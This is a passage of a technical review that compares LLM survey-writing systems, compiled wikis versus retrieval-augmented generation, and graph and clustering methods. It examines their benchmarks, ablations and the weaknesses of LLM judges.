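Nguyen and colleagues removed one part of SurveyG at a time and used GPT-4o to judge the results. The synthesis score fell from 92.2 out of 100 to 84.8 without the summaries that follow links from older to newer papers, to 83.7 without the summaries of closely connected papers, and to 88.7 without the agent that evaluates drafts. The other four content scores also fell each time. These results suggest that the summaries help the writer organise a field, much as comparison does in DeepSurvey.

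SurveyG had the highest citation recall, 91.4%, compared with 88.3% for SurveyForge. Nguyen and colleagues credit SurveyG's citation graph for the result. But they measured citation support only for complete systems, not for SurveyG without the graph, and the two systems also differ in other ways.

The AutoSurvey baseline raises a further doubt because its citation scores are identical to the ones its developers published in 2024, although Nguyen and colleagues describe using a different writing model and different topics. They may have copied the earlier scores. The SGMC and SurveyX papers report the same scores, too.

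Pedinotti and Santus ran a much better controlled comparison for STRUCTSURVEY. They took 33 published surveys in computational linguistics and let each system use only the papers those surveys cited. STRUCTSURVEY and SurveyForge used the same language model, writing procedure and kind of outline. The only intended difference was that STRUCTSURVEY could extract lists and relations from the abstracts and build them into a graph.

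The graph improved an LLM judge's scores for the surveys' logical structure, depth and synthesis, but not for critical analysis. The surveys also included more of the words in the human versions, with ROUGE-1 recall up by 2.9 points. ROUGE precision, the share of the surveys' own words that appeared in the human versions, did not fall. Pedinotti and Santus regard precision as sensitive to hallucination, and by that measure there is no sign that the graph reduced hallucination.

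But word overlap is a crude test of truth. Changing "asphalt" to "air" in a sentence about cooling alters only one word but may make the claim false. A survey can also make an accurate point that the human authors left out. The design would be a good test of structured retrieval if researchers also checked whether the cited papers supported each claim.

### The missing test

None of these experiments compares writing from notes with writing from the same papers without notes while keeping everything else the same. A useful test would use one fixed collection of full-text papers and give every version of the system the same outline, the same papers for each subsection and the same citation checks. One version would write from notes, one from excerpts with the same total length as the notes, and one from the full papers.

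The version with excerpts would separate the effect of the analysis in the notes from the effect of a shorter input. A fourth version that adds cluster-level comparisons would show whether they help beyond the notes.

The judge would have to read the original papers, and people would need to check a sample of its verdicts. Researchers should also report how many claims each version makes, how precise those claims are and how many cite several papers. Otherwise a version could score well by making fewer or vaguer claims.

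The test would also need more than three runs. Given DeepSurvey's variation in recall, about 14 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points at the 5% significance level. Comparing the versions topic by topic might reduce the number of runs needed. DeepSurvey costs about $0.47 per survey, so 14 runs of three versions on 25 topics would cost roughly $500 to generate. The version that reads full papers, the judge and the human checks would add to this cost.

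## Does an evidence base compiled in advance beat searching when needed?

Researchers have run closer tests on question-answering systems, comparing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the sources after a question arrives, with answering from a *compiled wiki*, a set of linked pages that a model wrote beforehand. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, proposed the compiled wiki in April 2026. According to *LLM Wiki*, a page of online notes, Karpathy finds that a well-kept wiki of about 100 articles answers questions better than RAG.

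DeepSurvey builds an evidence base for one survey, whereas a wiki is kept and expanded as new sources arrive. A model's reading of a source can then help answer many questions, but any mistakes in that reading can also last longer.

### How LLM-Wiki builds and repairs its pages

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-Wiki, a system built at Tencent's WeChat. Each page in the wiki covers one person, place, event or concept, and contains alternative names, a one-line summary, key facts, links to related pages and references to the sources. For example, the page on John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst, links to a page on Ernest I, labelled as John's father. If a user asks when John V's father died, the model finds John's page, follows the link and reads that Ernest died on 12 June 1516. A single search could easily fail because the passage with the date may not mention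 John.

The system takes in the sources one passage at a time. A model selects up to five existing pages relevant to the passage, updates them, and writes new ones. A program checks the result for structural errors, such as links to missing pages. A model checks whether the cited source supports the facts on each page, and compares samples of related pages to find contradictions.

The system records these errors in a file called the *Error Book*. Each entry describes the error, its probable cause and a rule for avoiding it, such as not adding details about a person that the cited source doesn't support. The system adds the rules from open entries to the prompt for later passages and closes an entry once the error stops appearing.

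It also repairs existing pages. A program fixes structural errors after every batch, while a model periodically corrects unsupported facts, contradictions and incomplete pages. After all the sources have been added, the program and the model alternate for three rounds, because a repair can introduce a new error.

Broken links and badly formatted references made up 58% to 84% of the recorded errors in four wikis, and unsupported facts made up 6% to 13%. False facts may still be common, because a model finds only the ones it recognises, whereas a program can find every broken link.

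### Where LLM-Wiki gains and where it doesn't

Ming and colleagues compared LLM-Wiki with seven baselines on 500 questions from each of three public test sets. The questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and every system answered with the same model, GLM-5.1. The score, answer F1, measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. LLM-Wiki scored 84, 74 and 91 on the three sets. The strongest rival, a graph-based system called LightRAG, scored 2 to 8 points lower.

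A fourth set, AuthTrace, has 2,099 questions about the works of five Chinese prose writers. It groups the questions by how many documents each answer requires. The table gives scores out of 100 from an LLM judge. HippoRAG 2, another graph-based system, is the best baseline overall.

| Documents needed | Keyword search | HippoRAG 2 | LLM-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75.4 | 78.3 | 76.0 |
| Two or three | 48.5 | 59.6 | 64.6 |
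| Four or more | 30.4 | 46.5 | 55.4 |

The wiki helps a great deal when the evidence is scattered across documents, but is hardly better than keyword search when the evidence is in one document. Ming and colleagues suggest that the wiki's pages sometimes leave out fine details.

These scores measure whether answers are correct, not whether a source supports them. With no documents, GLM-5.1 scored 46 to 64 on the three public sets, so some correct answers probably came from memory. The same model wrote the wiki and could have put remembered facts into its pages. If those facts were true, answers that used them would count as correct.

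### A preregistered comparison

Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, looks at research papers, which are closer to the material of a literature review. Cochran fixed the questions, predictions and decision rules before any scoring. One run broke the registered procedure because the wiki system began answering 77 minutes before the registration time, but the questions and scoring rules had already been final for 43 hours.

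The corpus was 24 papers, eight each from AI ethics and law, climate science, and precision medicine. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.7 to answer the same 13 questions. Cochran labelled eight questions in advance as likely to favour the wiki, three as likely to favour RAG and two as neutral.

The RAG system searched once and passed the five best passages to the model. The wiki system had Claude Opus 4.7 compile the papers into linked pages, which the same model then browsed for up to 30 turns per question. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria without knowing which system had written them.

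Cochran predicted that the wiki would score at least two points higher on synthesis, both for connecting papers and for organising the answer. On the four questions that tested this, the wiki led by 6.6 points on connections but only 1.6 on organisation, averaged over the two judges. Under the registered rules, the prediction was weakly supported. The lead on connections stays above 5.8 points if any one question is removed.

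RAG was predicted to score at least as high on *groundedness* (how well an answer's claims trace back to the source material) for three questions about single facts. It scored 0.7 points higher, which met the rule for supporting the prediction. But Gemini's scores alone would have refuted the prediction, and three questions are too few to settle it.

The last prediction was that the wiki would take more tokens to build but fewer to query. Building it took 905 million tokens, compared with 1.4 million for the search index. Most of the wiki's tokens came from rereading stored text, for which providers charge about a tenth of the normal rate. After adjusting for this discount, the wiki still took about 100 times as many tokens to build as the index. The prediction failed because the wiki also used 21 times as many tokens per question as RAG.

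### What splitting the question recovers

When a question connects several papers, a single search may not cover them all, because it returns only five passages. Cochran therefore tested a variant that needs no wiki. The model first splits each question into two to five parts, the system searches separately for each part, and the model writes one answer from everything found.

The table compares the three systems. The first two rows average both judges' scores on the four synthesis questions, while the other rows cover all 13.

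| | Single search | Split question | Compiled wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting papers, out of 10 | 3.25 | 9.50 | 9.88 |
| Organisation, out of 10 | 7.88 | 9.38 | 9.50, then 9.12 when rescored |
| Tokens per question | 6,000 | 38,000 | 127,000 |
| Words per answer | 385 | 604 | 740 |
| Cited claims fully supported | 54% | 32% | 42% |
| Cited claims with no support | 12% | 32% | 7% |

Splitting the question removed 94% of the gap on connections and all of the gap on organisation, while using less than a third of the wiki's tokens. It was no faster, because the searches ran one after another.

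The remaining 0.38 points cannot be credited to the compiled pages. The wiki system and the split-question system used different text, searched it differently and used different amounts of computation. The wiki system's answers were also longer, which left more room to connect papers. With four questions, the difference could easily be due to chance. But both systems scored so close to 10 that there may have been too little room on the scale for a real advantage for the wiki to show.

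The split-question system appears to do poorly on the last two rows, which are more relevant to unsupported claims. This result is tentative because it comes from an LLM judge and nobody checked that system's claims by hand.

For the other two systems, two people labelled 100 cited claims. Both found 78% of RAG's claims supported, and they found 78% or 86% of the wiki's supported, depending on the person. They found no support for 16% of RAG's claims and for 6% or 10% of the wiki's, a difference that could be due to chance. Their labels matched on 94 claims, but the judge's labels matched one person's on only 69 and the other's on only 65. The judge often labelled a claim partly supported when they accepted it.

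The hand check also exposed an error in Cochran's first version, which reported that the judge rated 40% of the wiki's cited claims as fully supported and only 19% of RAG's. The scoring program had cut each passage to its first 1,500 characters, which shortened the evidence for nearly all of RAG's claims and none of the wiki's. With full passages, RAG's figure rose to 54%, and Cochran withdrew the claim that the wiki's citations were better supported.

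Even the corrected figures rest on different checks for the two systems. The judge and the people checked RAG's claims against the papers but the wiki's claims against wiki pages, so errors made in compiling the pages do not count against the wiki.

### When the judges reverse the result

The two judges disagreed about which system's answers were better grounded. Across all 13 questions, GPT-5.4 gave RAG 7.0 and the wiki 6.3, while Gemini gave RAG 8.2 and the wiki 9.7. On one question about a single fact, GPT-5.4 gave RAG 9 and the wiki 6, while Gemini gave RAG 4 and the wiki 10. The rank correlation between the judges' groundedness scores was close to zero, at 0.04. The judges disagreed in the same way when they compared the wiki with the split-question system.

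They agreed much better on connections between papers, with a correlation of 0.81. Cochran suggests that judges can apply this criterion more consistently because it requires something countable, synthesis across at least two papers, whereas groundedness depends on an overall impression. The study used only four criteria, too few to confirm this explanation, but it shows that a single judge's groundedness score is weak evidence for either system.

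### Course material and the choice of pages

*Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (Wright, 2027) describes a study from September 2026 that compared a wiki with RAG on material from a machine-learning course. Claude Opus 5 answered 59 questions once with each system. GPT-5 mini scored the answers and judged whether every claim came from the text Claude had received.

| | Questions | RAG score | Wiki score | RAG grounded | Wiki grounded |
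|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single topic | 45 | 9.33 | 9.96 | 87% | 98% |
| Across pages | 14 | 8.14 | 9.93 | 64% | 100% |

The wiki's advantage in both score and groundedness was about three times larger on questions that span pages. Wright's confidence intervals account for the choice of questions, but not for variation in the answers or the judge's verdicts. Measuring that variation would require repeated runs.

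However, the model received the same fixed set of wiki sections for every question, and they covered all the material the questions were about. The RAG system retrieved only five of 21 pieces of text for each question, so it could miss relevant ones. Its two clear misses returned the wiki's index and status pages, so its search index also seems to have included parts of the wiki. If so, both systems used compiled text, and the study shows the benefit of having all the relevant pages rather than the benefit of compiling them.

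Wright emphasises that 9 of RAG's 11 ungrounded answers came after the search had found relevant text. The model added details that the excerpts did not support, perhaps because it tends to fill in the missing text around isolated excerpts. But the excerpts may not have contained enough information to answer the question, especially when that information was spread over several pages. Giving the model the full pages the excerpts came from would help test Wright's explanation.

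### Better pages or more searching?

A wiki could do better because its pages bring together facts that are scattered in the sources, or because its model does more work per question. Cochran's split-question result favours the second explanation. The best evidence for the first comes from LLM-Wiki's ablations, in which Ming and colleagues removed either the compiled pages or the repeated searching. The table compares these versions with their ordinary RAG baseline, using answer F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

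| Text and search | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source passages, one search | 76.4 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Source passages, repeated searches | 77.8 | 66.9 | 84.4 |
| Wiki pages, one search | 72.2 | 60.1 | 78.9 |
| Wiki pages, repeated searches | 83.9 | 73.9 | 91.1 |

With one search, the wiki pages did slightly worse than the source passages. With repeated searches, they did 6 to 7 points better. The pages therefore seem to help mainly when the model can follow links between them. The comparison is imperfect because the top row uses a different search method and the researchers do not report how much scores varied between runs. Turning off the Error Book also lowered the full system's scores by 3 to 4 points, though the test does not separate the effects of repaired links and corrected facts.

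Repeated searching of the passages closed between a fifth and just under half of the gap between ordinary RAG and LLM-Wiki. In Cochran's study, splitting the question closed nearly all of it. The types of question may explain the difference. For a question about John V's father, the model must identify Ernest before it can look up the date, and a link makes that step easy. A question that compares several papers often has parts that a model can list at the start, so separate searches work well. Many comparisons in a literature review are of the second type, although tracing a result back through earlier papers is more like the first.

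The largest test is in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). Over 128 sessions, Claude Opus 5 agents built a wiki from about 350,000 internal company files (some 420 million tokens). *LLM Wiki* gives the results on 25 questions. With the wiki alone, the share of grading criteria met rose from 13% to 48% as the wiki grew, compared with 53% for search alone and 61% for both together. On 24 merger questions that needed several documents, the wiki scored 87% and search 73%. When one document held the answer, the wiki added nothing.

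With only 25 questions, the gain from 53% to 61% is uncertain. But the pattern matches LLM-Wiki's results on AuthTrace and suggests using a wiki alongside the sources rather than as a replacement for them. A wiki covers only what its writers thought worth recording, and with 420 million tokens of source text, they must leave out almost everything.

To tell whether better results come from better pages or from extra work, researchers would need to give each system the same number of tokens per question and ask for answers of the same length.

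### What reuse costs and saves

Compiling an evidence base in advance saves computation only if each later use takes less computation than a search. Using Cochran's wiki took more, so no number of questions could make up for the computation needed to build it. This result depends on how the model reads the wiki. Cochran's agent opened pages over many turns, and a model normally has to process the whole conversation again at each turn.

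LLM-Wiki's agent read an average of 2.5 to 3.9 pages per question and took about as long as ordinary RAG, between 15 and 27 seconds. Ming and colleagues do not report tokens per question. Cochran cites a comparison by Bailing Zhang on 28 questions about university grant policies, in which a system that retrieved wiki pages directly instead of browsing used a fraction of the text that ordinary retrieval did. Its citation recall was higher (0.242 against 0.095) but still very low.

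A small wiki can also fit entirely in the model's input. The system processes the text once and stores the result, so the model can answer later questions without reading it again. Huerta (2026) tested this in *WiCER* on 6,800 questions in 17 subject areas. On curated material, this approach scored 4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for RAG, and began answering about seven times faster. It scored below RAG when there was more text. Compiling the wiki without checks also lost important facts. WiCER therefore tests the wiki with questions, finds which facts are missing and compiles it again with those facts protected. This protects only facts that the test questions cover.

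In Anthropic's test, adding the wiki to search saved about 20,000 tokens per question. At that rate, a wiki that took as many tokens to build as Cochran's would need to answer roughly 7,000 to 8,000 questions to make up for them, even with repeated readings counted at their reduced price. The two systems are very different, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a wiki must either be used heavily or take far fewer tokens to build. The same notes on the test describe one wiki that was 1.77 times as long as its sources.

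Compiling evidence in advance helps a writing system such as DeepSurvey, because its writer does not have to browse and every subsection reuses the same evidence base. That reuse may justify careful notes even for a single survey. A permanent wiki makes more sense when many people ask about the same collection, or when someone regularly updates the same review.

### When the sources change

A permanent evidence base also must be updated when its sources change. Suppose a correction to the asphalt study changes its figure from 12 °C to 8 °C. A search system can replace one document in its index, but a wiki may have the old figure on the study's page, in a comparison table and in an overview of urban cooling. Until someone revises all three, the model may give either figure, depending on which page it reads.

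Source links make it easier to update pages when a study is corrected, because the system can look up every page that cites it. They help less with a new study, which no page cites yet. LLM-Wiki selects at most five existing pages to consider for each new passage, so if a finding affects six, at least one will stay out of date. Ming and colleagues say outdated facts would still be a problem in large, changing collections.

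Citation checks can miss this problem too. If the wiki keeps a copy of the original article, the outdated 12 °C claim will still match its source. Catching the error would require checking whether a newer version of the article exists.

Recompiling the whole wiki after each change would keep it current but take a lot of computation. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (Huerta, 2026) proposes updating it selectively. A model scores each incoming document for importance, and the system adds the highest-scoring facts until it reaches a token limit. Older additions gradually lose priority, and the system occasionally recompiles the whole wiki.

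For financial news, Huerta estimates an article's importance by predicting whether the company's share price will become unusually volatile. Volatility was 1.49 times as high after articles the model marked as important as after others. Volatility is therefore a usable signal for investors, but an obscure correction to a scientific paper may make a page false without causing any measurable change.

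The evaluation of the finished answers is less convincing. On financial news, the system scored slightly better than a wiki built with perfect knowledge of which documents would matter. Huerta attributes problems in this test to the LLM judge's handling of facts newer than its training data. A judge trained before those facts emerged is poorly suited to testing whether a wiki is up to date.

Outdated material can be worse than none. In *The State of Agent Memory*, Bronsdon (2026) reports a test in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The test concerned an agent's own records, not a wiki of documents, but a wiki that adds findings without revising old ones could fail the same way. Huang, Bai and colleagues also warn in *DeepRefine* that gaps and errors in compiled knowledge bases compound with repeated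 use.

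## When do clusters and graphs help, and who should build them?

DeepSurvey uses a language model to sort papers into themes, but removing that step and the comparisons together did not change its citation recall. Perhaps an algorithm that doesn't interpret text should sort the papers instead. It can group them using their reference lists, which already record some of the relations between papers.

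### Grouping papers by what they cite

*Bibliographic coupling* is the number of references that two papers share. Here are four invented papers and the works they cite.

| Paper | Subject | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| A | Street trees and asphalt | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | Street trees and air temperature | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| C | Heat and hospital admissions | 5, 6, 7 |
| D | Heat and deaths | 6, 7, 8 |

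A and B share works 2, 3 and 4, so their coupling is 3. C and D have a coupling of 2, B and C have a coupling of 1, and the other pairs share no works. A clustering algorithm looks for groups of papers with more coupling among themselves than chance would produce. The widely used Louvain algorithm would put A with B and C with D.

Anyone with the reference lists can count these links again. But two teams in different fields may study the same question and cite none of the same papers. A coupling of 3 also doesn't show whether A and B agree. A person or a model still has to read the papers and describe what each group is about.

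### The York University experiment

*How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested how much of this work a model can do by itself. The researchers collected 100 published reviews that grouped papers by bibliographic coupling and described each group in words. They reran each review's search query, which returned a median of 492 papers, and used the Louvain algorithm to divide the results into as many groups as the review had (a median of five).

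A language model then described each group under six conditions, or pipelines. In the simplest, it received only the query and the number of groups. In the most structured, it received the ten papers with the strongest links in each of Louvain's groups.

The descriptions don't list every paper that belongs to a group, so the researchers inferred the membership. A program turned each description and each paper's title and abstract into embeddings and assigned every paper to the closest description. The researchers then compared this grouping with Louvain's using the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how far two groupings agree about which papers belong together:

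index = (pairs together in both − pairs expected by chance) ÷ (maximum pairs − pairs expected by chance)

The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose Louvain divides six papers into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while the descriptions divide them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Four pairs of papers are together in both groupings, compared with an average of 2.8 expected by chance. The maximum used in the index is 6.5, the average of the 6 pairs that Louvain groups together and the 7 that the descriptions do. The index is therefore (4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32, so placing just one of the six papers differently lowers it from 1 to 0.32.

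The table gives the median index for each pipeline. The last column shows a second analysis, in which the algorithm linked papers when one cited the other.

| What the model received | Shared references | Direct citations |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| All papers | 0.076 | 0.133 |
| All papers, from which it first selected some | 0.077 | 0.155 |
| All papers, already grouped | 0.183 | 0.325 |
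| Grouped papers, from which it first selected some | 0.150 | 0.298 |
| Top ten papers in each group | 0.161 | 0.333 |
| (Human descriptions) | 0.046 | not tested |

Giving the model the groups more than doubled the index, while giving it every title and abstract hardly raised the index at all. The same pattern appeared on a subset of 20 reviews with both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures for direct citations are less certain, because every pipeline's share of wins in that analysis is a multiple of 5%, which suggests it covered only about 20 reviews.

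### What the index rewards

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude that models are better at interpreting a structure than at creating one. The experiment supports this less strongly than the table suggests, because the index measures agreement with Louvain's own groups. Three of the pipelines had received those groups, so they had in effect been given the answer. The others had only titles and abstracts, without reference lists, so they couldn't count shared references.

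Another of their measures, *modularity*, is how much coupling within groups exceeds what chance would produce. It doesn't use Louvain's labels, although Louvain searches for groups with high modularity. The median was 0.098 with the query only, 0.155 with all papers and 0.169 with papers already grouped. By this measure, most of the gain came from reading the papers and only a little from receiving them in groups.

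The index also explains why the human descriptions did so badly. Their writers were explaining a field to readers, based on their own collection and groups, but the test measures whether the descriptions can sort a rebuilt collection into somebody else's groups. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez accept this limit and say that a higher score does not mean greater insight. They also had two people compare the descriptions for five of the reviews. Both rated the human descriptions below those from the pipelines with given groups and above those from the query alone, but five reviews are too few for a firm conclusion.

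Models do much better when the target is a grouping by topic. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave current models the papers cited in 72 surveys of language-model research and asked them to build a hierarchy of categories. At the lowest reasoning effort, the index measured against the surveys' own categories ranged from 0.22 for GPT-5.6-sol to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Two graduate students independently did the same task on ten of the surveys. Their groupings agreed with each other at an index of only 0.23, while the models' groupings agreed with the surveys' own at 0.36. Experts can clearly differ on how to divide a field, so a low index doesn't necessarily mean a bad grouping. The models may have had an advantage, because the surveys are highly cited and their categories could well be in the training data.

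Even a little outside structure can help with this task. Some models divide papers into too many small categories. When Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues told the older GPT-5 how many categories the experts had used, its index on 15 surveys rose from 0.13 to 0.21. Telling it how many levels to use made it match the experts' depth, but its index fell from 0.29 to 0.15, and two-thirds of its lowest-level categories contained a single paper.

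### Selecting the evidence first

To check whether the descriptions are true to the papers they cite, which none of these scores measures, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez matched each sentence in the cited abstracts to the most similar sentence in the description and averaged the similarities. The best results came from the pipeline that selected papers from the ungrouped collection before writing and from the one that received the top ten papers in each group. The pipeline that wrote directly from the whole collection scored worst.

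Selecting papers first therefore seems to improve grounding even when nobody supplies the groups, probably because the model has less unrelated text to draw on. But when the model already had the groups, selection lowered the index from 0.183 to 0.150, perhaps because the description then covered less of each group.

The evidence for the top-ten pipeline is harder to interpret because its prompt was stricter than the others. The prompt barred outside knowledge and required the model to base every statement on the supplied titles and abstracts. Mohammadi found that an instruction like that can reduce unsupported claims by itself.

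Similarity, like word overlap, is a weak test of whether a source supports a claim. The result for references written from memory is more reliable. When the model had only the query, many of its references matched a real title, but fewer also had the right year and first author.

### How GraphRAG builds a graph

Reference lists show that papers are related but not how. A graph of entities and relations can store more specific links, such as which company bought another. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that builds such a graph from ordinary text. It is designed for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. A search for a few passages can't answer those questions.

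The system splits the documents into passages, and a model lists the entities in each passage, the relations between them and a short description of each. The model can also extract factual claims. A program merges entities with identical names and gives more weight to relations that appear more often. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities, and keeps dividing those into smaller communities until they can't be divided further.

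Next, a model writes a summary of every community, starting with the smallest. If the material for a larger community is too long, the system replaces some of it with the summaries of the smaller communities inside it. To answer a question, the system divides the summaries into batches. A model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates that answer's helpfulness from 0 to 100. It then writes the final answer from the highest-rated partial answers.

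An algorithm forms the communities, as in the York experiment, but it works from links that a model extracts from the text, and the model can add claims the text doesn't make. In an example from Edge and colleagues, a passage about an invented chipmaker, NeoChip, states that Quantum Systems acquired it in 2016 and that its shares have just begun trading. The model records that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until it went public. The passage doesn't state this, and Quantum Systems could have sold the company in between.

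### Which questions gain and which lose

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared several graph systems with plain RAG, using the same writing model and passages of the same length. It tested two versions of GraphRAG. *Global search* uses the summaries of large communities, while *local search* uses the entities closest to the question, their relations and the summaries of small communities. HippoRAG 2 instead uses its graph to find original passages, which it gives to the writing model.

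The table shows results with Llama 3.1 8B as the writing model. The scores for single facts and linked facts measure word overlap with the correct answer (F1), and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Type of question | Plain RAG | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 64.8 | 63.0 | 54.5 | 61.0 |
| Details in novels | 55.3 | 46.9 | 30.9 | 55.8 |
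| Linked facts | 60.0 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 63.0 |
| Comparisons between documents | 57.6 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| Order of events in time | 30.7 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 49.9 |
| No answer in the documents | 96.0 | 80.1 | 19.3 | 85.7 |

The graph systems gained about 20 points on questions about time, which often require dates from several documents, but at most about 6 points on comparisons. They lost 2 to 10 points on single facts. Global search did especially badly on details, probably because summaries of large communities leave them out. Systems that give the writing model only the extracted relations did worse still, scoring 34.3 on single facts. About a third of the entities in the correct answers were missing from their graphs.

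The last row matters most for hallucination. The correct response to these questions is that the documents do not contain enough information. Plain RAG produced this response 96% of the time, and global search only 19%. A high-level summary is probably loosely relevant to almost any question, and Joren and colleagues found that a model is less likely to abstain when it has relevant text.

Much of the graph's advantage may come from the amount of text it retrieves. In these tests, local GraphRAG gave the writing model an average of 9,770 tokens per question, compared with 3,631 for plain RAG. Han and colleagues therefore let plain RAG retrieve about as much text as GraphRAG and tested both with Llama 3.1 70B.

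| Type of question | Plain RAG | Plain RAG with more text | GraphRAG, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between documents | 56.3 | 59.6 | 60.2 |
| Order of events in time | 25.7 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| No answer in the documents | 91.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| All questions | 65.8 | 71.0 | 71.2 |

The extra text closed nearly all of the overall gap and about three-quarters of the gap on questions about time. It also made plain RAG somewhat less accurate on questions without an answer.

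### Another benchmark, with mixed results

*When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with harder questions about old novels and medical guidelines. The table gives accuracy out of 100 for three of the test's four task types. Plain RAG here includes a reranker, and all results use GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

| Task and text | Plain RAG | Microsoft's GraphRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
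|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, novels | 60.9 | 49.3 | 60.1 |
| Simple facts, medical | 64.7 | 38.6 | 66.3 |
| Complex reasoning, novels | 42.9 | 50.9 | 53.4 |
| Complex reasoning, medical | 58.6 | 47.0 | 62.0 |
| Summaries, novels | 51.3 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| Summaries, medical | 65.8 | 41.9 | 63.1 |

On the novels, Microsoft's GraphRAG scored nearly 12 points lower on simple facts but 8 points higher on complex reasoning. On the medical guidelines, it scored lower on every task. The text it retrieved from the guidelines scored below 6 out of 100 for relevance, so the writing model had to find the evidence among a lot of unrelated material.

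HippoRAG 2 gained 10 points on complex reasoning about the novels. Longer prompts can't explain much of that gain, because its prompts averaged 1,008 tokens, compared with 879 for plain RAG. Microsoft's GraphRAG used about 39,000 tokens with local search and over 330,000 with global search. A graph can therefore help without making the input much longer, at least when it leads to suitable passages.

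However, the test may favour graphs, because Xiang and colleagues generated its questions from entities and relations they had extracted from the texts. An earlier test, in *From Local to Global*, relied on an LLM judge, which preferred GraphRAG's answers for both comprehensiveness and diversity. Such judgments can depend on the order in which the answers are presented. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o compare meeting summaries for comprehensiveness, it chose local GraphRAG's summary 97% of the time in one order and 12% in the other.

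In judgments averaged over both orders, global GraphRAG's summaries were still rated at least as diverse as plain RAG's, but less comprehensive. Most of the questions were about particular people or events, so this doesn't refute the original result for questions about whole collections. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) also corrected for irrelevant questions and biased judging, and found that three graph methods had smaller advantages than earlier papers reported.

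Newer studies don't consistently favour one method either. *From Flat to Structural* (2026) found a strong advantage for graphs in grading students' short answers. On the criterion that depends most on chains of reasoning, the original HippoRAG scored 0.649, compared with 0.322 for plain RAG. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) found that simpler forms of RAG were often competitive on collections that mix text with structured records, but the best results came from an agent that chose its own searches with a few specialised tools.

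The kind of link a graph stores may need to suit the text. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes a graph of causal relations that improved answers about medicine, but on novels, a model did better with the whole text and no graph. Microsoft's GraphRAG helped with novels but not with medicine, so we can't predict from the subject alone whether a graph will help.

### Finding passages or adding facts

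A graph can help a system find passages that an ordinary search would miss, or give the writing model facts in a compact form. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) tested these two uses separately with the same graph. Their baseline retrieved three passages. One version added up to eight facts from the graph, taken only from documents the search had already found. The other used the graph to retrieve up to two more passages, without adding any facts.

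The table shows average results across four writing models. An answer counts as supported if an LLM judge found that it followed from the text the writing model had received.

| Questions | Measure | Search alone | With graph facts | With linked passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked facts | Correct | 48.5% | 50.5% | 65.5% |
| | Supported | 43.5% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Across research papers | Correct | 73.0% | 76.5% | 86.0% |
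| | Supported | 69.0% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Comparisons | Correct | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| | Supported | 83.5% | 72.0% | 86.0% |

Adding passages improved both measures on the first two sets of questions. Adding facts hardly changed accuracy, and on two of the three sets it lowered the share of supported answers. This may be because a fact such as "street trees cool cities" omits the conditions in the original passage, and the model then relies on the broader claim.

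The comparison questions name both things they compare, so an ordinary search usually found all the evidence. For questions about linked facts, the search found all the evidence only 22% of the time, and adding the graph raised this to 46%. Jonah and colleagues conclude that a graph helps when the search has missed evidence, which would also explain why simple factual questions gain so little.

The experiment lacks an important control, a baseline given two extra passages from an ordinary search, so some of the gain could come from retrieving five passages instead of three. Each set also had only 50 questions, and the team wrote the cross-paper questions around entities already in the graph. The questions about linked facts came from an existing benchmark, so they are the fairer test.

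### Who should build the structure?

Structure may help only when its source is more reliable than the writing model, and results from Han and colleagues offer some support for this. Llama 3.1 70B's overall accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.1% when GPT-4o built the graph instead of GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 8B did not benefit (68.7% against 69.0%).

However, both models became worse at recognising questions without an answer, with accuracy falling from 88.7% to 81.1% for the larger model and from 80.1% to 70.4% for the smaller one. A better graph may contain more relations that seem to answer a question but do not. For a system that writes cited reports, this loss of accuracy could cancel out the benefit.

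The model that builds the graph doesn't always have to be better than the one that writes from it. In the experiment by Jonah and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini built the graph and was also one of the four writing models. When it was given the linked passages, its accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on linked facts and by 28 on questions across papers, as much as or more than most of the other models gained. The graph helped because the writing model still read the original passages. A false link might lead the writer to read an irrelevant passage or miss a useful one, but it would not give the writer a false statement.

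The case for a more reliable builder is therefore strongest when the structure replaces the sources, as community summaries and lists of relations do. When the structure only helps to find the sources, a model can build it, and whether to build it depends mainly on whether an ordinary search would miss the evidence.

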